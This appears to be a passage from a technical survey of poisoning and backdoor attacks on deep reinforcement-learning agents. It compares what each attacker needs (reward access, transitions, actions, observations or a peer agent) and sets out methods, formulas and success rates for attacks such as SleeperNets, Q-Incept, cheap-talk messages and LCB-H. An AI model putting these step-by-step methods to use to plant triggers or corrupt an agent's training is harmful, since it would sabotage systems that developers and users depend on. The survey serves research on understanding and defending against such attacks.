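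Two further experiments separate the effects of rewriting actions and of knowing their values. In CAGE-2, a simulated network-defence task, Q-Incept had a success rate of 93.2 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. When the researchers stopped only the action replacement, the success rate stayed below 5 percent. In Highway Merge, Q-Incept reached only 61.6 percent, perhaps because training lasts just 100,000 steps and Q̂, its estimate of the values, has little time to improve. An attacker with the same power to change the record, but a fully trained estimate from the start, reached 93.4 percent.

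Value estimates can also go out of date, which is a problem when attacking DQN because the agent reuses stored steps. A step that the attacker poisoned early on may no longer be a good one to poison after the agent's policy has changed. Rathbun and colleagues therefore poisoned steps as the DQN agent drew them from the store, and their attack reached a success rate of 92.6 percent in Q\*bert at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent.

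### Newer attacks still use rewards

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also uses value information. It chooses where to insert triggers by advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. This places a small number of triggers in the states where the choice of action matters most.

In 2026, *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced SpecDRL, which combines three techniques. The attacker hides the trigger in input changes that have little effect on the network. The attacker chooses which steps to poison using the total reward from each step to the end of the episode and the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the agent's value estimate and the corrected estimate it calculates after seeing the next reward and state. Finally, the attacker adjusts the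 false rewards to keep the agent's value estimates nearly consistent with one another, and limits how much the total return can change.

SpecDRL had a success rate near 100 percent in 12 Atari games while preserving performance on the benign task. But Atari is a weak test of whether a backdoor attack works in general, because Rathbun and colleagues had already found Breakout and Q\*bert highly susceptible to much simpler attacks. SpecDRL mainly improves efficiency and concealment. The attacker still needs both kinds of access, to read the rewards when choosing the steps and then to change those rewards.

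### What an attacker loses without each kind of access

The table gives the value of each action in the two-action example as immediate reward plus discounted future value. In the last row, the attacker gives the target action a high future value, as in Q-Incept, but does not change the rewards.

| Attack | Target action | Safe action | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 9 = 9 | safe action |
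| Fixed bonus and penalty of 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 9 = 8 | safe action |
| Fixed bonus and penalty of 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 | −5 + 9 = 4 | target action |
| SleeperNets | 1 + 0 = 1 | −9 + 9 = 0 | target action |
| Either method, rewards limited to 0–1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 9 = 9 | safe action |
| Q-Incept | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 | target action |
| Good future for the target action, rewards unchanged | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 | neither |

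Even the weaker attacker in *TrojDRL*, who tampers only with the environment, controls the rewards. An attacker whose simulator returns only states has no write access to the rewards, so they can't directly set the first number in each sum, the reward. They have to influence the second number, the future value, by changing which states the agent's actions lead to.

The last row of the table shows why making the target action harmless isn't enough. If the simulator executed the safe action whenever the agent chose the target action, both actions would be worth 9 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either one. An attacker with write access to the rewards could break the tie with a bonus of any size, but an attacker without it has to make the other actions lead somewhere worse. If the simulator also sent the agent into the crash whenever it chose the safe action, the target action would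 be worth 9 and the safe action 0.

An attacker who cannot change rewards also loses the correction on the preceding step. In SleeperNets, the attacker can make a triggered state worth much less than the same state without the trigger, then offset this by adding 7.2 points to the reward on the step before. Without that correction, if triggered states are worth less than usual, the agent may learn to avoid the places where the trigger appears. The attacker therefore needs the agent to do about as well when it obeys the trigger as it would have done without the trigger.

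Without read access to rewards, the attacker no longer knows which future states are good. Suppose the attacker wrote the simulator and can send the agent to either of two states, one worth 10 and the other worth 0, but cannot tell which is which. If the attacker guesses wrong, the agent reaches the worthless state whenever it takes the target action, and it learns to avoid that action. A rule that works for one task may also fail in another. The Turtlebot loses 100 points when it crashes, for example, but an agent in a demolition game might gain points for crashing.

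Reading rewards and changing them are each useful to an attacker without the other. A TrojDRL attacker changes rewards without reading the original ones and still succeeds in tasks where single actions matter little. An attacker who could read rewards but not change them could learn which states are valuable and use that knowledge to redirect the agent. An attacker who can do neither and knows nothing about the task needs a punishment that makes the agent worse off in almost any task.

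## Poisoning through observations alone

A simulator's author who cannot set the rewards could also leave the transitions unchanged and alter only what the agent observes. The robot then moves as it should, and every reward is correct. This attack has no effect on some learners, as *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) proved for an attacker who adds a message to each observation.

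The message is a few extra numbers that the attacker computes from the current state using a rule f, which stays fixed throughout the victim's training. An agent in state s observes the pair (s, f(s)), so it still sees the whole true state. The message affects neither the next state nor the reward, and the attacker doesn't see the agent's actions or parameters. "Cheap talk" is an economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and change nobody's payoff. Lu and colleagues suggest real channels of this kind, such as a billboard in view of a self-driving car or tags on items in a recommender system.

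### Why a learner with a table is immune

Proposition 1 concerns a learner that stores a separate entry for every pair of state and message. If each state's entries start out the same for every message, the attacker's choice of rule does not affect what the agent does during training.

The proof compares two copies of the victim, one trained with rule f and the other with rule g. The first copy sees only pairs of the form (s, f(s)), and the second only (s, g(s)). At the start, the copies act alike in every state because the initial entries are equal. Suppose they still act alike after some number of updates. Since messages affect neither transitions nor rewards, both copies then have the same chance of any sequence of states, actions and rewards. The learning rule makes the same corrections to the matching entries, so the copies also act alike after the next update. By induction, they act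 alike throughout training, and the attacker's choice of rule only relabels the rows of the table.

This argument does not hold for a neural network, because correcting its output for one pair also changes its output for others, and the messages influence which ones.

Proposition 2 covers any learner that provably reaches an optimal policy in every task, whether or not it uses a table. A task with messages is just another task with a larger set of states, so the learner reaches an optimal policy there too. The values of actions under that policy satisfy

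Q(s, f(s), a) = expected value of [r + γ max Q(s′, f(s′), a′)], with the maximum over a′

Neither the reward r nor the probability of reaching s′ depends on the messages. Deleting the messages from the equation gives the equation for the original task, so the best possible return is the same with or without them. The messages can still make learning much slower.

The same reasoning applies to a trigger that appears at random. In the earlier two-action example, the safe action is worth 9 and the target action 0. If the trigger changes only the observation, those values are the same with or without it. A tabular learner therefore learns to prefer the safe action in both cases.

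An attacker who changes only observations therefore has to exploit the way networks generalise. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) distinguish attacks on observations, which exploit weaknesses in how the victim's network generalises, from their own attack on rewards, which exploits how the agent explores.

Neither proposition rules out a backdoor in a network, because both concern only the pairs of state and message that occur in training. After training, the attacker can send a message that the agent has never seen in that state. A table still holds its initial entry for the new pair, so the agent acts as if it were untrained. The attacker can therefore disrupt the agent but not choose its action. A network extrapolates from its training, which the attacker's earlier messages may have shaped, so an agent can earn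 the best possible return on the benign task and still respond to the attacker's messages later.

### Steering a finished agent with messages

Lu and colleagues built such an attack using two neural networks that generate messages. One supplies messages while the victim trains, and the other takes over after training, with the attacker's goal as an extra input. In Reacher, for example, the victim trains a simulated robot arm to reach a blue circle, but the attacker wants the trained agent to reach a yellow circle at a random position instead.

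Lu and colleagues describe the training messages as creating spurious correlations in the victim's policy. Suppose one message were high whenever the arm should turn left. The network might learn to rely on it, even though it could work out the right action from the true state. The attacker could later send a high message at any time to make the arm turn left.

It is hard to calculate how a message early in training will affect the finished agent, because its influence passes through thousands of network updates. Lu and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, a form of systematic trial and error:

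1. Add random noise to the parameters of both message rules to make many variants.
2. For each variant, train a new victim from scratch on the victim's own task, using the training messages.
3. Use the second rule to steer the finished victim, and score how well it meets the attacker's goal.
4. Move the parameters towards the variants that scored well, then repeat.

If x stands for the parameters, ε for the noise, σ for its size and F for the score, the direction of the move is the average of

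ε F(x + σε) / σ

Each value of F requires a complete training run. In Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, Lu and colleagues could train 8,192 victims at once on one graphics processor. Over 1,024 rounds, they trained 8,388,608 victims in two hours on four processors. This was possible because each victim had only two hidden layers of 32 units and learned from only 32 rounds of experience. The longest run, for Reacher, took 20 hours.

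Lu and colleagues compared the attack with an agent they trained directly on the attacker's goal, with full control over the actions. Steering the victim by messages worked nearly as well in Cartpole, Reacher and a pendulum task. The attacker had only one attempt at each trained victim and had never practised on it.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether victims would be as easy to steer without the attacker's training messages. They trained other victims with messages from a random fixed rule, then trained an attacker on the finished agents. In Reacher, this attacker still could not steer the victims as well as direct control would. In the pendulum task, the researchers held the state fixed and varied the message. Ten victims trained with the attacker's messages took a wide range of actions as the message changed, and all ten responded in nearly the same way. Victims trained with random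 messages had a much narrower range. The attacker's training messages had therefore made the victims more responsive and more predictable.

In separate experiments, Lu and colleagues used the messages only to change how well victims learned. Harmful messages greatly reduced the victims' rewards during training, and helpful ones made them learn faster. In Cartpole, updates from early and late in an episode worked against each other when the messages were harmful and reinforced each other when they were helpful. The updates interact this way because they change shared parameters, which is the only means of attack that Proposition 1 leaves possible.

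Planning over whole training runs also mattered. Lu and colleagues tried an attacker that learned alongside the victim and could change its rule during training, but the victim eventually learned to ignore its messages.

The attack has been shown only on small tasks, and it sends a message at every training step, whereas most backdoor attacks show a trigger at only a small percentage of steps. The score in step 3 counts only the attacker's goal, so the method doesn't directly protect the victim's benign return. A victim might question the extra numbers in its observations, but Lu and colleagues point out that many tasks already include features the agent doesn't need. For example, two of the four numbers in Cartpole are unnecessary, and altering them harmed training about as much as adding new ones.

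During the victim's real training, the attacker neither sees nor changes any rewards. But step 2 requires a copy of the task, including its reward function, and a training algorithm for the practice victims. Lu and colleagues tested the attack on victims trained in the same way as the practice ones, so their results don't establish how well it would work on a victim trained with a different algorithm or reward.

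### Aligning the training gradient

In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) changed pixels in the training images by amounts too small to notice easily. Their method relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. The attacker wants the victim's ordinary training step to reduce the attacker's loss too.

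Let g_train be the gradient of the victim's training loss on the altered images. Let g_adv be the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is low when the network gives the target action a probability near 1 in a triggered state. The attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise

L_align = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (|g_train| |g_adv|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The alignment loss is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. The attacker may change each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most a fixed amount (1 or 8 in the experiments). PPO discards old experience as the policy changes, so the attacker has to compute new alterations throughout training.

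In one Breakout experiment, Foley and colleagues used a watermark of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen as the trigger. They altered 5 percent of the training data, changing each colour value by up to 8. When they added the watermark to 1,024 arbitrary states, the trained agents gave the target action an average probability of 97.2 to 99.5 percent, depending on which of the four actions was the target. Performance without the watermark fell only slightly.

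The 5 percent is the share of altered images, which differs from a poisoning rate. The attacker's loss includes the watermark, so the victim does not need to see it during training. A victim who searched the training images for a repeated pattern might find nothing.

Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions, was harder. For this game, Foley and colleagues report detailed figures for a different cue, a single game state that did not occur in training. In that state, a clean agent fired up and to the right 71.9 percent of the time. Its average score in the game was 1,696. The table shows the results of altering 25 percent of the training data, averaged over ten agents for each target action.

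| Target action | Probability (changes up to 1) | Score (changes up to 1) | Probability (changes up to 8) | Score (changes up to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77.4% | 1,126 | 92.5% | 948 |
| Down | 30.1% | 951 | 65.6% | 858 |
| Up-right | 76.3% | 1,979 | 88.0% | 2,139 |
| Down-left | 78.6% | 927 | 85.3% | 842 |

The attack had little effect on the agent's scores when the target action resembled what the agent would have done anyway. For the other three actions, scores fell by about a third to a half, so a victim with a clean agent for comparison would probably notice. The watermark also worked in Seaquest, but again reduced performance.

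All these results depend on access to the victim's own network. Foley and colleagues computed alterations on one Breakout agent and used them to train another. Even with all the training data altered by up to 8, the second agent gave the target action a probability of zero in all four cases. They suggest the attack failed because the two networks started from different random parameters and were at different stages of training, and they propose computing the alterations on many agents at once. Lu and colleagues' attack may avoid this problem because it selects messages that work across thousands of differently initialised victims.

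Foley and colleagues' attacker doesn't control the rewards, as they say, but does need to read them or numbers derived from them to calculate g_train. This is because PPO's training loss depends on how much better each action turned out than expected, which is calculated from the rewards. The attacker also needs the network's parameters and the loss function. Anyone who can read a network between updates and alter its training images could probably alter the rewards too, so the main benefit of leaving them alone is concealment. A simulator's author can't read the network between updates, and so could not carry out this attack.

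### An early attack without a trigger

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) described an earlier attack that steered training through pixels. The attacker could change the images that a DQN agent received in the game Pong, but not the score. The attacker first trained a policy to lose, using the negative of the game score as its reward. While the victim trained, the attacker also trained a replica of the victim's network on the same experience. Before each new image reached the victim, the attacker altered it so that the replica gave the highest value to the action the losing policy would have taken.

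This was meant to corrupt learning because DQN corrects its estimates using the highest value it assigns to any action in the next state. The replica was a reasonable substitute for the victim's network because more than 70 percent of the alterations that misled one network also misled another trained on the same experience. The attacked agent's score soon fell below that of an ordinary agent and stayed there.

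The experiment compared scores while the attacker was still altering the images, so it doesn't show whether the agent had learned to lose or was being misled by each new image. In either case there was no backdoor, since the attacker wanted the agent to play badly all the time.

The attack wasn't reward-free either. Behzadan and Munir assume that the attacker knows the reward function, though they add that an attacker could estimate it by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. In their procedure, the attacker also observes the reward at every step to train the replica. The attacker must know the format of the victim's inputs and roughly how often DQN updates the older copy of its network, but doesn't need the victim's parameters.

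### Newer attacks that change only images

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes an attacker who can add a printed patch to camera images but cannot modify the reward function, the network's architecture or the robot's laser scanner. Because the scanner's readings vary, the same patch appears alongside many different observations. The attack therefore trains an image generator to produce a family of patches instead of one. On a real TurtleBot3 robot, the attack succeeded 83.5 percent of the time, but 43.4 percent with one fixed patch. Without the trigger, the backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1 percent of trials, compared with 91.1 percent for a clean agent.

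The attacker has much more power than this description suggests, because it effectively runs the training. After each normal PPO update, the training procedure selects the 5 percent of steps with the largest positive or negative advantages, which it calculates from the rewards. It then adds patches to those images and makes a second update, which uses the attacker's own loss to push the network directly towards the target action. A victim's training program would not make that second update just because some images contained a patch. The experiment is still good evidence that such a backdoor can work on a physical robot.

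Poisoning an agent by changing only images is much easier when the agent learns by imitation. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, studied agents that learn without rewards by copying a demonstrator's action in each state. In a car-racing game, they added a small red square to 5 percent of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.3 percent of the dataset, without changing any actions. When the square appeared, the trained agent accelerated 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for a clean agent, and its ordinary score hardly changed.

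The method works because the attacker adds the square after the demonstrator has acted, so the square always accompanies acceleration in the altered data. An outer-loop attacker could try something similar in reinforcement learning by adding a trigger only to stored steps in which the agent took the target action. Even a tabular learner might then prefer that action in triggered states, because it would have no experience of any other action there. Proposition 1 would not apply, since the trigger would depend on the action as well as the state. An attacker who rigs the simulator cannot use this method, because the simulator has to return each observation before the agent responds to it.

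### Whether Daze was the first reward-free backdoor

Rathbun and colleagues claim that Daze was the first reward-free backdoor attack. SCAB, the attack that uses a rigged opponent, casts doubt on this claim, as do the papers by Lu and colleagues and by Foley and colleagues, neither of which Rathbun and colleagues cite. The table compares what each attacker needs.

| Attack | Changes rewards | Sees the victim's rewards | Uses the victim's parameters | Needs to know beforehand | Plants a backdoor |
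|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | no | yes | no | reward function, input format, update frequency | no |
| Foley and colleagues | no | yes, or numbers derived from them | yes | training loss | yes |
| Lu and colleagues | no | no | no | the task, its reward function and a similar training method | yes |
| Kalra and colleagues | no rewards exist | no rewards exist | no | the demonstrations | yes |
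| *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* | no | yes, through advantages | yes, and updates them | the training procedure | yes |
| Rathbun and colleagues | no | no | no | nothing about the task | yes |

If "reward-free" means that the attacker can neither read nor change the victim's rewards, Lu and colleagues published such an attack three years before Daze and two years before SCAB. They call it a backdoor, although the attacker sends a changing stream of messages instead of showing one trigger to get one action. Other attacks that count as backdoors also install a whole alternative policy, so this difference excludes theirs only if the definition is limited to backdoors with a fixed target action.

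A stronger defence of Rathbun and colleagues is that knowing the reward function is a kind of access to rewards, even if the attacker never sees the victim's training. Lu and colleagues' attacker needed that knowledge to prepare the messages, and the developer of a general-purpose simulator doesn't have it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Daze is the first of these attacks to need neither the victim's rewards nor any knowledge of the task.

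## Poisoning through transitions when the attacker knows the task

An attacker who knows an agent's reward function can change what the agent learns without altering any rewards, by changing where the agent's actions lead. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is possible. Their attacker knows the original rewards and transition probabilities, but not the agent's learning algorithm. The attacker wants the agent to adopt a target policy, which sets one action for each state. An action is disobedient if it departs from that policy.

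### Making a policy win by a margin

The attack succeeds if the target policy π† earns at least ε more per step, on average over the long run, than every other policy π:

ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε

Here ρ is a policy's average reward per step and ε is a margin that the attacker chooses. With a larger margin, a learner loses more reward by deviating from the attacker's target policy, so it stops deviating sooner.

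The number of rival policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions per state, the target policy has 15 rivals in a four-state task and more than 10³⁰ in a 100-state task. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to make the target policy outperform its neighbours, which differ from it in a single state, so the four-state task needs four comparisons and the 100-state task needs 100.

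If the attacker can change rewards, a solution always exists. Suppose a neighbour, a policy that differs from the target policy in one state, earns 0.3 points more per step than the target, and the attacker wants the target to lead by a margin of 0.1. If the neighbour spends 20 percent of its time in that state, the attacker deducts (0.3 + 0.1) / 0.2 = 2 points from the reward for the action it takes there. This lowers the neighbour's average reward by 0.4 points per step, which puts it 0.1 behind the target.

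This theorem assumes the attacker can lower rewards without limit. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies tasks that resist limited reward poisoning under stricter assumptions. Rewards are a weighted sum of features that different actions share, the weights are bounded, and the attacker may not change the reward for the behaviour it wants. Lowering the reward of one action can then lower others too. An optimisation problem gives the largest margin the attacker can achieve. If this margin is not positive, the total amount of poisoning has to grow in proportion to the length of training, even against a learner with no defences. Checking this margin also separated easy from hard targets in approximations of deep reinforcement-learning tasks, though the guarantee covers only the approximations.

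Changing transitions is not guaranteed to work. If every reward is the same, all policies earn the same amount, and no rerouting can make one better than another. The attack also fails if all the rewards lie within ε of each other, because two averages of those rewards can't differ by more than ε. An attacker can always lower a reward further, but once an unwanted action leads to the worst state with probability 1, changing transitions can't make that action any worse.

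### Sending disobedient actions to the worst state

To show when transition poisoning works, Rakhsha and colleagues built an attack that uses the worst state as a sink. The attacker calculates the value of every state under the target policy, then makes actions that deviate from that policy more likely to lead to the lowest-value state. Actions that follow the policy keep their original transitions, so the state values under it don't change and the attacker can handle each deviating action separately.

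An extended version of the paper, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, covers discounted rewards as well. There, the attack lowers the value of a disobedient action a in state s by

γ × Σ (1 − δ) P(s, a, s′) [V(s′) − V_min], summed over the next states s′ that the attacker targets

P is the original transition probability, V_min is the value of the worst state, and δ is the share of each original probability that the attacker must leave in place. Suppose a disobedient action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to one worth 4 with probability 0.2, while V_min is 1, γ is 0.9 and δ is close to zero. Rerouting the action to the worst state lowers its discounted future value from 7.92 to about 0.9, a drop of about 7 points.

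That may still not be enough, because the attack leaves the immediate reward alone. If the disobedient action earns 8 points at once and the target action is worth 7 in total, the agent will still disobey. For average rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for success, which has to hold for every disobedient action that isn't already worse by the required margin:

R(s, π†(s)) − R(s, a) + B(s) − V_min − δ × span ≥ ε(1 + D)

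B(s) is the expected value of the next state if the agent obeys, and the span is the gap between the best and worst state values. The left side is the agent's immediate gain from obeying plus its loss from going to the worst state, corrected for the probability the attacker must leave in place. D is the longest expected travel time between any two states under the target policy. It appears because an agent that returns to s slowly is rarely punished for disobeying there, so each punishment has to be larger.

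The construction fails in the earlier two-action example because the target action already leads to the crash, which is the worst state. Rerouting the safe action to the crash only makes the two actions equally bad. To make the target action better than the safe one, the attacker must also improve what follows the target action.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks on a chain of four states in which the agent can move left or right. Two states give a reward of 0.5, a third gives −0.5, and the researchers varied the reward of the fourth between −5 and 5. A move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise, the next state is random. The target policy is to always move right. Reward poisoning worked at every margin they tried, up to 1, but larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. Transition poisoning became infeasible once the margin exceeded 0.85, even when the attacker could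 also change the transitions of actions that follow the target policy.

Transition poisoning is also harder to compute, because changing the transitions changes how much time the agent spends in each state. On a 100-state version of the chain, finding a reward attack took less than a second, while finding a general transition attack took 157 seconds. Restricting the attack to disobedient actions cut the time to about one second, although the resulting attacks could make much larger changes to the task.

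That restriction helps the attacker when the victim learns by trial and error. Regret is the total reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start, and many algorithms for small tasks guarantee that it grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the poisoned task, the target policy is the best one and disobeying it loses reward, so a learner with this guarantee must disobey less often over time. An attacker who alters only disobedient steps then intervenes less and less often. Rakhsha and colleagues confirmed this with a learner called UCRL, but neural networks trained with PPO or DQN don't generally have such a guarantee.

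The extended paper also combines transition and reward poisoning. Moving probability from a good state to the worst one saves the attacker effort only if the two states differ enough in value, so the combined attack reroutes transitions from the best states first and changes rewards when that takes less effort. The combination takes less effort than either method alone, but it requires write access to rewards.

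### How an attacker might reroute a step

In a simulator, a jump to the worst state could look absurd. For example, a Turtlebot waiting at the edge of the intersection might suddenly appear in the middle of a collision. The constraint allows this because it only limits how far the attacker can reduce the probabilities of existing transitions, and doesn't prevent the attacker from adding physically impossible ones.

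*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes less direct methods, in which attackers adjust a setting that controls the dynamics, replace the transition probabilities outright, or falsify the states that the victim observes. One version shuffles the states at random, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact transition probabilities. Random shuffling hides the real task from the victim, but it does not by itself favour the attacker's chosen action.

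*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) restricts false next states to ones the agent could really have reached. After each step, the attacker sometimes replaces the reported state with one chosen at random from the states the same action could have led to. The attacker has to know which states are reachable, but not their probabilities. In a maze, the attack made a Q-learning agent learn a route through penalised squares, and the target action at the critical junction scored 1 point higher than the alternatives, as intended. However, the attacker also read and changed the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that false states alone would have been enough.

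### Replacing the agent's actions

An attacker can avoid impossible transitions by replacing the agent's chosen action before the environment executes it. Liu and Lai (2021) call this action poisoning in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*. The environment returns the next state and reward for the executed action, but the agent attributes both to the action it chose. Unlike the worst-state construction, this lets the attacker change the immediate reward that follows a choice without editing any rewards. But the attacker can only use outcomes that some available action would produce.

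Liu and Lai begin with a white-box attacker, who knows the task's rewards and transitions. The simplest method is to swap two actions. The attacker executes the best action when the agent chooses the target action, and the target action when the agent chooses the best action. This makes the target policy appear to be the best.

They see two drawbacks in this exchange: the attacker has to keep intervening after the agent has learned to obey, and the agent's rewards don't suffer. The second would be useful to a backdoor attacker, because training scores would look normal and the target action would have its real, harmful effect only after the agent left the rigged environment.

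Their main white-box method, the α-portion attack, leaves obedient actions alone. When the agent disobeys, the attacker executes the worst available action with probability α and the target action otherwise. If V†(s) is the value of obeying in state s and Q†(s, a) is the value of taking action a and obeying afterwards, every disobedient choice is worth

V†(s) − α [V†(s) − min Q†(s, a)], with the minimum over all actions a

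For example, if obeying is worth 6 and the worst action is worth 2, disobeying is worth 5 when α is 0.25 and 2 when α is 1. An attacker who knows the worst action can set α to 1.

The attack requires the target action to be better than the worst available action in every state, at every step of an episode. Otherwise the bracket is zero and disobedience adds no regret. The two-action example fails this requirement because no available action is worse than crashing. Where the requirement holds, the expected number of disobedient steps is at most the learner's regret bound divided by the product of α and the smallest bracket.

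The black-box attacker starts with no knowledge of the task or the learning algorithm, and has to discover the worst actions during the victim's training. Liu and Lai call this attack LCB-H. The attacker observes every state, every action and every reward, and proceeds as follows in episodes of H steps:

1. If the agent obeys, execute its action.
2. If it disobeys, execute the target action with probability 1 − 1/H. Otherwise, execute the action that currently looks worst.
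3. After the episode, use the recorded rewards to update the estimated value of each executed action.

To find the action that looks worst, the attacker subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each action's estimate and picks the lowest. Rarely tried actions have large allowances, so the attacker tests them.

The estimates need a correction because the attacker wants to know what would happen if the agent took the target action at every step after the action being tested. If any later step in the episode used a suspected worst action, the rewards that followed the tested action get zero weight. Otherwise, to compensate, the attacker multiplies them by H/(H − 1) for each later step where it substituted the target action. When H is 10, nine such steps multiply the rewards by about 2.6. A larger chance of executing the worst action would make these factors larger and the estimates less stable.

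Liu and Lai tested LCB-H on three learners in a ring of ten states with five actions. Over a billion episodes, the numbers of disobedient steps and replaced actions grew only logarithmically, and the attack did nearly as well as one that knew the task in advance. The theoretical bound is far looser. For a task of this size, the part that accounts for the attacker's own exploration alone exceeds 150 million disobedient steps.

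When actions are continuous, such as wheel speeds, the attacker can't list every alternative and needs a different search. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that accepts any action within a chosen distance of the target. The attacker repeatedly splits the range of possible actions in two and concentrates on the parts that seem worst. It can also wait for some episodes before interfering. Actions close to the target ordinarily have similar values, which can guide the agent towards it. The attack removes that guidance by punishing every action outside the accepted region. It worked against PPO, TD3 and DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 improves on. It needs no model of the task or the agent, but like LCB-H it reads the reward at every step.

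### When changing rewards or actions alone is not enough

In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which every reward, including a false one, must lie between 0 and 1. They allow the attacker to interfere only when the agent doesn't take the action the attacker wants. An attacker who interfered when the agent did take that action would have to keep doing so for as long as the agent kept taking it, so the total interference would grow with the length of training.

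They proved that under these rules there is a task in which neither changing only the rewards nor changing only the actions works. The task has two states and lasts two steps. In each state, the agent can stay or switch to the other state. Switching gives a reward of 1 from either state, while staying gives 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. The attacker wants the agent to always stay.

The table compares two plans for an agent that starts in state 1. The last row drops the rule that protects obedient actions.

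| What the attacker does | Stay, then stay | Switch, then stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| Cuts the reward for switching to 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Executes "stay" when the agent chooses "switch" | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Does both | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Exchanges the two actions at every step | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 |

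An attacker who changes only rewards can't stop the agent from reaching state 2, where it receives a reward of 0.6 even if it follows the target policy. An attacker who changes only actions can keep the agent in state 1, but switching is then worth exactly as much as staying, so the attack fails to make the target policy strictly better.

This agrees with Liu and Lai's attack, which requires an action worse than the target action to substitute. Staying is the worst choice in both states at both steps, so no such action exists. The last row shows that without the rule protecting obedient actions, Liu and Lai's exchange makes staying the best choice throughout, with no change to rewards. The theorem therefore limits attacks that must interfere less as training goes on, but it doesn't rule out every attack that changes actions in this task.

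Rangi and colleagues also proved that changing both actions and rewards always works when the target actions have positive average rewards. When the agent chooses another action, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent ends up where the target action would have taken it, but with a smaller reward. The attacker needs no knowledge of the task, and the total amount of tampering grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu and Lai report a similar pattern for several agents learning together. Attacks on actions alone or rewards alone have limits, while a mixed attack can succeed with total tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training.

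### Poisoning through a second agent

Sometimes the attacker controls only another agent in the same environment. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker alters this peer's behaviour while the victim trains. The environment's rules and reward function stay the same, but the victim's next state and reward can both depend on the peer's actions, so a new peer policy effectively changes the victim's task.

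The simplest example is a one-step matching game. The peer plays A or B. The victim can also play A or B, and earns 1 point if it matches the peer and 0 if it doesn't. Or it can do nothing and earn r points, where r is between 0 and 1. Normally the peer always plays A, so the victim learns to play A. The attacker wants it to do nothing.

A peer that always plays B teaches the victim to play B, so the attacker has to make the peer unpredictable. If the peer plays A with probability q, the victim's better guess earns the larger of q and 1 − q, which reaches its minimum of 0.5 when q is 0.5. So doing nothing can beat guessing by a margin ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. With r at 0.4, the attacker can't succeed however the peer behaves, whereas an attacker with write access could raise r.

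Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large task. The problem is hard because the peer affects both the victim's reward in each state and how often the victim reaches that state. If the peer affects only the rewards, the problem becomes easy to solve.

When the peer's policy affects both the victim's rewards and its transitions, a search can find attacks by changing that policy a little at a time and recalculating how often the victim visits each state. In one test, the victim ordered stock for a warehouse and the attacker controlled demand. The search found attacks that changed the peer's normal behaviour much less than simple hand-made policies did. Attacks became harder when the victim optimised less exactly or when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time.

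A second method, which uses neural networks, trains the peer against a practice victim that learns by PPO on the real victim's reward function. In two games where the agents push each other, peers trained this way could steer new victims towards the target policy. The first method also requires the reward function, along with the transition probabilities. An attacker who controls only a peer therefore has less power over the environment but still needs to know what the victim is rewarded for.

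### What the attackers need from the rewards

The worst-state attacker uses the reward function to decide which state is worst, and the white-box action attacker uses it to rank the actions. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) criticises most attacks with guarantees for assuming an omniscient attacker, and proposes an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the environment. But attackers of this kind observe the interaction between learner and environment. The LCB-H attacker reads the rewards as they arrive instead of knowing them beforehand. If it saw only states and actions, it would lack the main input to all its value estimates.

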